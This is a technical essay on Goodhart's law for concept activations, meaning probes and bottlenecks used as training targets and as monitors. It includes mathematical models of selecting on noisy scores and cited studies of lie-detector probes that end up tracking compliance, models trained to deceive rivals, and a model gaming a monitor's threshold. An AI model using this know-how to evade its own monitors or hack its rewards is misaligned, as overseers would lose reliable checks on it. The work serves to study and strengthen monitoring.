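# Goodhart's law and named concept activations: how training targets and monitors built on them fail

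## Named concept activations, their two uses, and four ways a proxy can fail

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people use it as a target. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that in monetary policy, a seemingly reliable statistical regularity tends to break down when the authorities use it for control. The same problem arises whenever someone optimizes a proxy because the real goal is too slow or expensive to check. This is common in machine learning, because training requires a number to optimize and few human goals come as numbers.

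Some of these numbers are inside AI models. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations, most of which have no obvious meaning. Researchers can make one of them, or a combination of them, rise when a particular human concept is present, such as a bone spur in an x-ray or an unsupported claim. A *concept activation* is a number like this, named by a human and computed either by the model or by a small add-on from the model's internal state. The *intended concept* is what the name should mean, as judged by a careful human labeller or an exact check. Developers use concept activations to shape training and to enforce limits on what a finished model may do. The question throughout is how long the number keeps tracking the intended concept when it is used in these ways, and whether it stops gradually or suddenly.

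### How a number comes to carry a name

The most direct method builds the names into the network. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, described networks that work in two stages. A first part $g$ takes the input $x$ and predicts a list of named concepts, and a second part $f$ makes the final prediction from that list alone, so the whole model computes $f(g(x))$. In their knee x-ray model the list has ten entries, for features that radiologists grade (bone spurs, calcification, narrowing of the joint space), and the predicted severity of arthritis depends on the image only through those ten numbers. A model of this design is a *concept bottleneck model*. When both parts train together, each training example contributes the loss

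$$L_Y(f(g(x)); y) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}(g_j(x); c_j),$$

where $y$ is the correct severity, $c_j$ is the radiologist's label for concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much a mismatch with the concept labels costs. The second term is all that ties the number called "bone spurs" to bone spurs. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero the model turns into an ordinary network with ten unlabelled numbers in the middle. Even at a healthy $\lambda$ the numbers can carry information beyond what their names mean, an effect known as leakage.

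More often developers have a finished model with no named parts and go looking for the concept afterwards. Their usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations; Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed the practice and its shortcomings for language models. It takes two ingredients, according to Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*: a labelling function that assigns each input a value for the concept, and a simple model that learns to predict those values from the hidden activations. The linear version, in the notation of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is

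$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b).$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector of activations at layer $\ell$, $W$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $g$ (a different $g$ from the one above) turns the result into a probability.

A linear probe for a yes-or-no concept amounts to a direction in activation space, and one can use that direction itself. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collected pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. They trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, then took the vector perpendicular to the boundary between them. The more closely a new picture's activations align with that vector, the more "striped" the picture counts as.

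Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, distinguish bottlenecks from probes by causal necessity. A bottleneck concept lies on the path to the output, so editing it changes the output. A probe is outside that path and detects correlations, which the model may not use. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), for example, probes detected fabricated content better than chance in language models above one billion parameters, but pushing the activations along the probe's direction failed to produce factual output in any of the seven models tested.

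### What the labels settle and what they leave open

In all of these methods, the concept's name comes only from the labels. Training produces a number that agrees with the labels on the training examples, and that number measures whatever the labels actually meant on those examples.

The photographs used to train Koh and colleagues' bird-identification model came with noisy annotations for 112 attributes, so the researchers replaced each bird's labels with the majority label for its species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled "black wings". This was a sensible way to reduce noise, but the resulting activation measures membership of a species that mostly has black wings, so a white-winged crow would count as black-winged. Concept directions also depend on the choice of counterexamples. Kim and colleagues note that even a random set of images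 yields a vector, and they recommend repeating the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and discarding any concept whose results are inconsistent. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) reports that the vector depends on the random examples drawn as well as on the concept, so two teams with the same photographs of stripes can end up with different vectors called "striped".

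The standard safeguard is a test on examples held out from training. For probes, the usual measure is *AUROC*, the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and a value near 0 means the score ranks cases backwards. Held-out examples normally come from the same source as the training examples and share their quirks, which weakens this safeguard. Koh and colleagues concede in a footnote that a model can learn a spurious correlation and still show high concept accuracy if the validation set is skewed in the same way.

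In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) re-examined eight probes from earlier work that were meant to detect truth, lies or deception. Most of them did well at telling a model's honest answers from the falsehoods it produced while playing a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In another test, the true answer and the obedient answer differed. The model was given an easy sum and told to put the answer in square brackets, but the correct answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong answer appeared in square ones. On the language model Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on almost 130,000 responses scored an AUROC of 0.906 on the role-play answers and 0.032 on the sums. It ranked the obedient wrong answer as more truthful nearly every time. All but one of the other earlier probes also scored below 0.5 on the sums, and the exception had ranked answers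 backwards elsewhere. The honest answers in the training data had mostly also been compliant, and the probes had learned to track compliance.

The team's own probe, trained on examples in which obeying meant answering falsely, scored a perfect 1.000 on the same sums. This score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team designed the training data around the same confusion the test checks for. On another model, one older probe passed every test for known confusions but scored only 0.171 when true and false answers shared the same role-play prompt, so there are probably confusions nobody has listed yet.

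Sometimes two concepts have the same label on every training example, and more data of the same kind can't show which one a probe detects. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) had language models play a game in which the prompt states a secret bit and the model should tell it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. In conversations with allies, "the true bit" and "the answer the game calls for" always have the same label, so a probe fitted on those conversations is equally a probe for either. With rivals the labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for detecting the two must sum to one. For a model that had learned through reward to deceive rivals every time, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.006 as a truth detector, while a probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, including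 labelled deceptive ones, so separating the labels can't explain the whole improvement. Goodhart's law concerns a relation that held and then failed, but a probe's name can be wrong before any optimization. An evaluator who doesn't check for this will blame optimization for a fault in the labels.

### One activation used as a target or as a monitor

Suppose a language model that answers factual questions has an activation named "unsupported claim". Its developers paid annotators to read thousands of answers and mark the statements they could find no source for, then trained a probe to predict the marks. The probe outputs a score from 0 to 1.

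The developers may put the score into training by subtracting some multiple of it from the model's reward. Training then shifts the weights in whatever way lowers the score. An activation used in a loss, a reward or a selection rule is a *target*. Or the developers may keep the score out of training and use it to screen answers, sending those that score under 0.3 to the user and holding the rest for a human to review. An activation used to flag, block or route behaviour, but not in training, is a *monitor*.

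*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a system close to this one. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to grade claims made by a smaller model, Gemma-3-12B, and trained probes on the smaller model's activations to imitate the grades. Some of the probes act as a monitor, finding claims that are probably hallucinated (fabricated) and prompting the model to reconsider them. Others grade the retraction or correction that follows, and their score is the reward in further training. In this system, "hallucinated" means that Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the claim to be hallucinated, so the label includes any mistakes Gemini makes.

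Developers can turn a monitor into a target without noticing. Suppose the developers in the running example never train on the score. They may still train six versions of the model and ship the one with the fewest held-back answers. Their software may redraw a held-back answer until one gets through. An engineer may reword the model's standing instructions each week after looking at the flags. In each case someone uses the score to choose among alternatives, which makes it a target even though no training step used it. Prasad and colleagues do this openly when the trained model is in use. Their system draws up to 32 candidate corrections and keeps the one the probe rates highest.

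The difference is in *optimization strength*, which is how strongly outputs or weights are selected for a good score. One can measure it by counting samples or training steps, or by how far the model has moved from its starting point. Choosing among six models is weak selection, while a hundred thousand training steps may be very strong selection. A developer deciding how far to trust a monitor should ask how many choices have already been made using it.

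### The four variants

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe a "regulator" who cares about a goal $G$, can observe only a proxy $M$, and permits only those states of the world in which $M$ reaches some threshold. The gate above fits this description fairly well, with a low "unsupported claim" score in place of a high $M$. They define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, and they distinguish four ways this can happen.

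*Regressional Goodhart* needs only an imperfect proxy. In a simple model, the proxy is the goal plus noise, $M = G + \text{noise}$. States with a high $M$ tend to have both a high $G$ and positive noise, so the goal falls short of what the proxy suggests. In the running example, the lowest-scoring of a hundred drafts tends to be well supported, but the probe also tends to have erred in its favour.

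*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when optimization reaches states unlike those where the relationship between proxy and goal was observed. The proxy may be a simplification that is nearly right only in the ordinary range, or the relationship itself may change past some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant write the second case as $G = M + x$ up to a value $a$ and $G = M + y$ beyond it. A heavy penalty might drive the model to answers more clipped and hedged than any the annotators saw, and there would be no labels to check the low scores of those answers against.

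*Causal Goodhart* happens when the proxy and the goal are correlated in the data, but an intervention improves the proxy without affecting the goal. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades by altering them, without teaching the students anything more. If well-supported claims in the annotated answers usually came with a citation, the model can learn to add citations, which lowers the score without making the claims any better supported.

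*Adversarial Goodhart* requires a second agent with its own goal, who influences the proxy because the regulator uses it. For example, a seller who wants the model to vouch for a false product claim tries different wordings until one keeps the score under the threshold.

The variants often occur together, as Manheim and Garrabrant say, and the adversarial variant works through the other three. A single training run could teach the model to add citations, push its answers outside the annotated range as the citations accumulate, and end with a developer choosing the lowest-scoring checkpoint. The adversarial variant is also hard to distinguish when the score is a target. Gradient descent can produce a habit of decorative citation in a model with no significant aims, which is the causal variant. The variant becomes adversarial when the model, or someone using it, pursues another goal and treats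 the score as an obstacle.

The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* disputes this list, arguing that the regressional kind is not a case of Goodhart's law. Basketball teams that pick by height will miss the best player, because height predicts skill imperfectly. But height was already an imperfect measure and is no worse among the very tall, so the measure hasn't broken down, and the team's error is the ordinary error of any imperfect predictor. Manheim replied in a comment that his paper with Garrabrant had since tied this variant more clearly to the way two correlated quantities diverge at the extremes, and that his later posts on selection and control might clarify how it differs from the extremal kind.

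The objection to the word "collapse" seems right. In $M = G + \text{noise}$, a higher threshold lets through states with more lucky noise on average, but the rule linking proxy and goal stays the same, which doesn't fit well with the paper's starting definition. The variant is still worth keeping because it does mislead people. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes it as predictable disappointment, which a suitable statistical correction can remove in principle. It is most useful as a baseline for the shortfall to expect when selecting on any imperfect score, even if nothing else goes wrong. The post also warns that correlation usually drops when one looks only at a narrow range of cases, so a developer who checks the probe only on answers that passed the gate may see a collapse that never happened.

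### Gradual, abrupt, and two senses of lost meaning

As optimization gets stronger, the gap between the score and the intended concept can widen gradually or abruptly. In *gradual degradation*, the gap widens smoothly, so early measurements predict later ones. In an *abrupt break*, the score tracks the concept up to some point, then stops tracking it over a short further stretch of optimization or capability. This difference affects how much a developer can learn from a pilot test. If the decline is gradual, a pilot covering ten per cent of the planned training gives a decent forecast of the rest. If a break lies ahead, the same pilot can show no problems and still be little evidence about later training.

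The taxonomy suggests some answers but doesn't settle the questions. Demski and Garrabrant expect the extremal variant to change behaviour sharply, with little or no warning. They also expect the variants to appear in a set order as optimization increases: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. These are informal judgements, not based on measurements. The causal variant could set in suddenly or gradually. Manheim and Garrabrant remark that a teacher who changes only some of the grades makes them less useful but not useless, and a habit of decorative citation could likewise spread answer by answer.

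"Lost meaning" can refer to two different failures. In an *exploited reading*, the model's encoding of the concept and the probe's response to it are unchanged, but the model now produces outputs that the probe would always have scored wrongly. For example, an answer with an invented footnote gets a low score and would have got one at the start of training, but the model wrote no such answers then. In *representational drift*, where or how the model encodes the concept changes, so the unchanged probe no longer matches the encoding. A sentence that scored 0.9 before training may then score 0.2 after it.

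A saved copy of the earlier model helps show whether the model's encoding has moved or the text itself defeats the probe. In this arrangement, called a *frozen reader*, the saved copy processes the new answers and the probe scores its activations. If a baseless answer scores high on the frozen reader's activations but low on the current model's, the encoding has moved. If both scores are low, the text itself defeats the probe. Prasad and colleagues use a frozen reader in training by computing the reward from the original model's activations. The model in training therefore cannot earn reward by rearranging its own encoding, though it can still earn reward with text that the frozen reader scores incorrectly.

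Training a new probe on the changed model may be a simpler check, but it can mislead because the new probe may have learned to measure something else. Jayabahu ran one Llama model under 14 different standing instructions, with identical weights. Truth probes refitted for each instruction on conversations with allies scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on conversations with rivals, as if some instructions had reversed the encoding. A single unchanged probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Refitted probes did better elsewhere in the same work, when the model had to infer the bit instead of finding it in the prompt. They reached 1.000, while an unchanged probe fell as low as 0.282.

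Crossing the four variants with the two uses gives eight questions to put to the evidence.

| Variant | "Unsupported claim" as a target | "Unsupported claim" as a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | As training lowers the score, how far does the true rate of unsupported claims lag behind? | Of the answers that pass, how many pass only through error in the score? |
| Extremal | Does training carry answers outside the range that the annotators labelled, and at what point? | Do new topics or a more capable model bring answers unlike the labelled ones? |
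| Causal | Does the model lower the score by means that leave the claims as they were? | Do changes to prompts or training for other purposes shift the score without shifting support for the claims? |
| Adversarial | Does the model come to manage the score in the service of some other goal? | Can a user, or the model itself, find answers that stay under the threshold on purpose? |

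## Mathematical models of selecting on a noisy concept score

The simple model of the regressional variant, goal plus noise, is easy to work through in numbers. Let $G$ be the true value of the intended concept for some answer, and let $M$ be its score, so that

$$M = G + \xi,$$

where $\xi$ is the error. To make high scores the good ones, take $M$ to be a score for *support*, which is the "unsupported claim" activation with its sign reversed. A developer may draw $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest score, or set a threshold and redraw until an answer passes. Either way, stricter selection raises $M$. Whether it also raises $G$ depends mostly on how often very large errors occur.

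### Normal errors

Suppose that $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variance 1 for the concept and 0.25 for the error. An answer scores $m$. If its true value is $g$, its error must be $m-g$, so the probability density of $g$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{g^2}{2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{(m-g)^2}{2 \times 0.25}\right).$$

This product is another normal curve, so its mean is at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives $-g + 4(m-g) = 0$, so $g = 0.8m$. The expected concept value is therefore 0.8 times the score, and 0.8 is the concept's share of the total variance, $1/(1+0.25)$.

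The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1.25}$, about 1.12, and the highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The highest score is therefore about 2.80 on average, and the true value behind it is about 2.24. The same calculation for larger samples gives the following:

| Answers drawn | Average score of the winner | Its expected true value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
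| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 4.31 | 3.45 | 0.86 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.44 | 4.35 | 1.09 |

In this gradual degradation, the true value keeps rising while the gap between it and the score slowly widens. A developer who measures the ratio of 0.8 at 100 samples can use it to predict the result at a million.

Demski and Garrabrant warn that correlation can drop within a narrow range of cases, and it does here too. The correlation between score and concept is 0.89 over all answers, but about 0.53 within the top 1% and about 0.41 within the top 0.01%. The top scores are so close together that the differences between them are mostly error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that with normally distributed errors this correlation goes to zero, but extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's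 law*, call the result *benign* because the concept keeps rising while the correlation disappears.

### Heavier tails

An answer can get a very high score by being very good or by having a very large error. If errors are normally distributed, they become rare so quickly with size that a very high score usually takes some of both. Power-law and log-normal errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. With such errors, an extreme score most likely comes from one huge error on an ordinary answer.

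El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyzed a case in which the concept's true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an independent power-law error is added to it. Suppose the smallest error is 0.01 and the chance of an error above $x$ falls as $x^{-2.5}$. For any threshold $m$ of at least 1.01, an answer of true value $g$ passes with probability proportional to $(m-g)^{-2.5}$. At a threshold of 2, an answer of true value 1 is 5.7 times as likely to pass as an answer of true value 0. At a threshold of 11, it is only 1.3 times as likely, so passing is only weak evidence of a high true value.

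| Threshold | Share of answers that pass | Expected concept value of those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about half | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 in 60 | 0.99 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 4,900 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1 in 230,000 | 0.64 |
| 11 | 1 in 36 million | 0.52 |

The average would be 0.50 without any selection, so the strictest threshold barely raises it. Over all answers, the score in this example correlates with the concept at 0.999, high enough to pass almost any validation test.

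The decline is smooth on a logarithmic scale, taking several orders of magnitude in the number of samples. For a developer planning ahead, it matters more that a pilot that stopped at selecting one answer in 60 would have shown only improvement, so extrapolating from it would have missed the decline. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which the expected true value either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once as selection strengthens. Under those conditions the value can't repeatedly fall and recover, but a developer still has to find the point where it changes direction.

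El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough guide for errors of this kind. If score and concept correlate at $\rho$, keeping a smaller fraction of answers than about $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ can be counterproductive. This threshold is nearly half of all answers for a correlation of 0.9, and 14% for 0.99. Safely keeping the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. For the table above, the guide gives a stopping point of about 5%, somewhat before the actual peak.

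Exponential errors are the boundary case. The chance of passing is $e^{-\lambda(m-g)}$, the product of one factor that depends only on the threshold and another that depends only on the answer. Raising an already high threshold therefore reduces every answer's chance of passing by the same proportion, and the mix of answers that pass stays the same. With an average error of 0.1, the expected concept value stops rising at about 0.9. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimization is useless, as it is here, and *strong* when further optimization does harm.

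The effect of selecting on a noisy score depends on how heavy the error's tail is relative to the concept's. If both follow power laws and the error's tail is thinner, the correlation between score and concept among the top scores goes to 1. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general result for when selection fails. If the error is independent of the concept and meets a condition slightly stronger than the technical definition of heavy-tailed, and the concept's tail is sufficiently lighter, then the expected concept value falls back to its unselected average as the threshold rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had left open a question about log-normal errors. In their numerical calculations, which they treat with caution, the concept value rose, fell and then rose again. The theorem covers that case, so even if the second rise is real, the concept value must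 eventually fall back to its unselected average.

### Errors that depend on the concept

Most of these results assume that the size of the error does not depend on the concept. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption and sort the outcomes into four cases. With no Goodhart effect, the correlation stays positive and the concept goes to its maximum. In the benign case, the correlation is lost but the concept still goes to its maximum. In the weak case, the concept stays below some level short of its maximum, and in the strong case it goes to its minimum. A concept that rises and then falls back to its average is weak under these labels but strong under the earlier ones from El-Mhamdi and Hoang.

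For normal variables they find that dependence changes the discount but not the benign outcome. If the concept has variance $a$, the error variance $b$, and the two have covariance $c$, the expected concept value for high scores is about

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}$$

times the score, provided that the concept varies more than the error. With variances of 1 and 0.25, a covariance of $+0.25$ lowers the ratio from 0.8 to 0.71, and a covariance of $-0.25$ raises it to exactly 1.

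A well-trained probe's error naturally tends to be negatively correlated with the concept, which violates the independence assumption. A score is *calibrated* if the answers that score $m$ have an average true value of $m$. With imperfect information, a probe can only achieve this by pulling its estimates towards the average, so it understates the best answers and overstates the worst. Calibration is useful to a developer because the selected answers are, on average, as good as their scores. But the score must be calibrated at the extreme values that selection picks out, where there are few labelled examples.

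Noise that varies with the true value is more worrying. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the concept's true value is normally distributed with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true value is between $-1$ and 1, and zero otherwise. It averages zero at every true value and has no heavy tail. But about 97% of the answers scoring above 3 come from the noisy middle range, and the expected true value of all answers above that threshold is only about 0.34. Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit of this expected value as the threshold rises. A direct calculation gives 1, the top of the noisy range, but either way the expected true value stops improving while the score keeps rising. A probe could easily behave like this if, for instance, it scored vague claims less accurately than plain factual ones.

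Selection can do much more damage when the error depends on the concept value and has heavy tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors go with low concept values, and selection drives the concept to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give worse answers a thicker error tail, and selection drives the expected concept value to minus infinity, even though the error has the same mean and variance at every concept value. Both cases were constructed to show what is possible and are not evidence that real scores behave this way. They show that a developer who checks only the average size of the errors, even separately for good and bad answers, can miss the danger.

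### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers who train a language model on a score usually try to keep it close to its starting point. They measure the distance by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where $Q(x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $x$ and $P(x)$ is the trained model's probability. It is zero when the two agree, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Keeping the best of $n$ answers moves the distribution by at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ nats, which is 3.6 for 100 answers and 8.2 for 10,000. In training, the developer maximizes the average score minus $\beta$ times the divergence, hoping that the score remains trustworthy near the starting model.

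The penalty limits the average score if scores are light-tailed under the starting model. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that when the tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average score can rise by at most a constant times the square root of the divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that there is no such limit for heavy-tailed scores, because some distribution of answers has an arbitrarily high average score within any permitted divergence, however small.

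Their construction takes all answers scoring above some high level $t$ and makes them more likely, until together they have probability $c/t$. These answers score at least $t$, so the average rises by roughly $c$ or more. The cost in divergence is about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(M>t)}.$$

If $c = 10$ and the chance of a score above $x$ follows the power law $x^{-3}$, then with $t$ at 1,000 the new model gives a top-scoring answer 1% of the time. This raises the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the starting model. With $t$ at a million, the new model gives a top-scoring answer once in 100,000 answers. The gain is the same, but the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If the scores had an exponential tail, $e^{-x}$, a gain of 10 would require a divergence of about 10 nats at either value of $t$. The logarithm measures how unlikely the boosted answers were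 under the starting model. Under a heavy tail it grows more slowly than $t$, so the logarithm divided by $t$ approaches zero as $t$ grows.

When the error is heavy-tailed and the concept is light-tailed, such a model is no better than the one it started from. Almost all its answers are unchanged, and the rest have high scores because of errors in the scoring. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. They prove that such models exist but not that training finds them, and they think the score and the divergence are more likely to grow together under an ordinary penalty. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on divergence. Once the average score is very high, they argue, a model limited by a cap can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its other answers good.

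Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the concept, and the concept has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the expected concept value grow without bound. Experiments on reward models (models trained to score answers as people would) have nevertheless found that true quality falls under strong optimization. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because errors in practice depend on the concept.

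A different penalty can close the loophole in the score. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose the Rényi divergence, which for an order $\alpha > 1$ is

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \sum_x Q(x)\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Raising the ratio to a power increases the penalty for boosting very rare answers. At order 2, the penalty for the power-law trick above rises from 11.5 nats when $t$ is 1,000 to 18.4 nats when $t$ is a million and the boosted answers are rarer. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the average score for tails of the form $e^{-x^\theta}$, including heavy ones, but their proof doesn't cover power laws. The bound applies to the score, not the concept. Heavy tails of this form also meet the conditions of Kwa and colleagues' selection theorem,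 so the best-scoring answers could be no better than average even if a developer keeps the score bounded.

### Yes-or-no concepts

Annotators usually mark a claim as either supported or unsupported. The true value therefore can't rise indefinitely, and the relevant quantity is the probability that the selected answer is good. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) treat selection as a competition between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one.

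Suppose that right answers have normally distributed scores with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong answers have mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. The best of $n$ draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above its mean. With few samples the means matter most, and right answers win more often if their mean is higher. With many samples the spreads matter most. If wrong answers have the wider spread, their maximum eventually overtakes the other, at roughly

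$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

Past this point accuracy declines towards zero, even though neither distribution has heavy tails and right answers still score higher on average. The turning point is also very sensitive to the standard deviations. In the following table, the means are 1 apart and right answers have a standard deviation of 1.

| Standard deviation of wrong answers' scores | AUROC | Crossover $n^\star$ |
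|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.74 | about 270,000 |
| 1.3 | 0.73 | about 260 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | about 7 |

Three probes with almost the same AUROC would remain reliable under very different amounts of selection, because selection depends on extreme scores, while AUROC reflects typical pairs of answers. Yano and colleagues used reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Right answers had the higher average score, but wrong answers often had the wider spread, so this dangerous combination does occur in reward models. The results do not show whether it is equally common in concept probes, but a developer with labelled answers can check in minutes.

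### What a trained probe changes

A linear probe's raw score, $W h_\ell + b$, has no upper limit, but the probability computed from it can't exceed 1. Boosting rare, enormous raw scores therefore can't raise the average probability without limit. Kwa and colleagues likewise say that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart.

But squashing the raw number into a probability leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so someone who keeps the highest-scoring of 10,000 answers gets the same one either way, along with whatever error put it on top. Squashing does matter in training, because it shrinks the reward for raising the raw number further. Moving that number from 5 to 10 raises the probability only from 0.993 to 0.99995. The developer must also squash each answer's score separately to limit the effect of huge errors. If the developer averages raw, heavy-tailed scores and then squashes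 the average, a few huge errors can still push the result close to its maximum. Kwa and colleagues argue that training then does best if the model behaves like the starting model in nearly all its other answers.

Clipping goes further and treats every score above a cap as equal. In the normal example, if the developer caps the score at 2.8 and draws 10,000 answers, about 60 reach the cap. A random choice among those has an average value of 2.53, compared with 3.45 for the answer with the highest unclipped score. In the power-law example, a cap at 1 would hold the expected value near its peak of 0.99 however many answers the developer drew. Clipping therefore lowers the expected value somewhat when errors are light-tailed, but prevents a large loss when they are heavy-tailed. It can also damage a reward whose extremes are real. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading system with clipped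 profits would ignore huge gains and losses. Clipping is easier to justify for a yes-or-no concept, which has no such extremes.

The theorems differ in how well they fit a probe.

| Result | What it requires | Does a trained probe meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Steady discount (Majka and El-Mhamdi) | Concept and error jointly normal, with the concept varying more | Perhaps, for a graded concept and a raw score in the ordinary range; not for yes-or-no labels |
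| Plateau, or fall to the average (El-Mhamdi and Hoang) | Bounded concept, independent error with an exponential or power-law tail | The concept is often bounded; independence is doubtful, and the tail needs measuring |
| High average score at almost no KL cost (Kwa and colleagues) | Heavy-tailed score under the starting model | Not for a probability; an open question for a raw score |
| Concept rises without limit (Kwa and colleagues) | Light-tailed, independent error and an unbounded concept | No, for yes-or-no concepts |
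| Capped average score under a Rényi penalty (Zhang and colleagues) | Tails no heavier than $e^{-x^\theta}$ | Yes, for any bounded score |
| Crossover at $n^\star$ (Yano and colleagues) | Normal scores within each class, and independent draws | Labelled answers can settle it |

Independence is the assumption probes are least likely to meet. The lie detectors that von Klinski and colleagues tested had learned to track compliance, so their errors were concentrated on answers that were honest or obedient but not both. Because such errors depend on the kind of answer, averaging over more answers won't remove them.

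The developer can measure the tail of the errors. For a graded concept, the developer subtracts careful labels from the raw scores and looks at the largest positive errors. For a yes-or-no concept, the scores of the unsupported answers are enough. On a plot of the logarithm of the share of errors above $x$ against $x$, an exponential tail is a straight line, a normal tail bends downwards, and a heavy tail flattens out. The *Hill estimator* summarises the tail as a single number, the average logarithm of the ratio of each of the $K$ largest errors to the $(K+1)$th largest. For a power law, this number stays roughly constant over a range of $K$. It is noisy when $K$ is small, and a large $K$ includes errors that aren't part of the tail.

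*Best-of-Tails* (2026) adapts this estimator to scores between 0 and 1 by applying it to $1/(1-\text{score})$. This needs no labels, but it describes the tail of the scores rather than the tail of the errors. Kwa and colleagues also had to use scores in place of errors when they examined two reward models. The scores looked roughly normally distributed on answers from a chat model, but the result was less clear on random text. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required over 13 nats and raised average reward by less than 0.03, which is far from the catastrophic case. They regard light-tailed scores as strong evidence, but not proof, of light-tailed errors. A search of this kind can also miss inputs that a better one would find.

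Random labelling is a poor way to look for rare errors. If 3,000 labelled answers contain no serious overestimate, the true rate could still be one in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence, and a draw of 10,000 answers would then include about ten. Drawing the 10,000 first and labelling the hundred with the highest scores requires fewer labels. *Whether or Where?* (2026) similarly compares each answer's rank by score with its true value within a fixed pool of candidates. The comparison gives the same result for raw scores and probabilities, and it shows whether the highest-scoring answers are worse than those ranked just below them. It is valid only for the model that produced the pool, so a developer who trains on the score has to repeat it as the model's answers change.

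## Mathematical models in which optimization changes the situation

The calculations so far assume that the answers already exist and that the rule linking score to concept does not change as selection gets stricter. Optimization can break either assumption. In the extremal variant, it reaches answers for which a different rule holds. In the causal variant, it changes the answers in ways that raise the score without affecting the concept.

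### A threshold outside the tested range

Suppose that scores under the starting model follow a standard normal distribution. Up to a score of 3, the concept equals the score exactly, with no noise. Beyond 3, it falls by 10 for each further point:

$$G = \begin{cases} M & \text{if } M \le 3,\\ 3 - 10(M-3) & \text{if } M > 3.\end{cases}$$

About one answer in 741 scores above the threshold of 3, so the chance that a single answer doesn't is $\Phi(3) = 0.99865$. If the developer draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that it scores above 3 is $1-\Phi(3)^n$.

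| Answers drawn | Chance that the winner passes 3 | Average score of the winner | Its average concept value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3% | 1.54 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 13% | 2.51 | 2.10 |
| 1,000 | 74% | 3.24 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 3.85 | −5.52 |

A test with weak optimization gives almost no warning. Suppose the developer runs a pilot that keeps the best of 10 answers, repeats it 50 times and labels every winner. There is a 51% chance that no winner scores above 3. In that case every label matches the score exactly, and more precise labels would not help, because the labelled answers contain no information about what happens above 3. The usual validation figure, the correlation between score and concept over all answers, is 0.99, so it gives no warning either.

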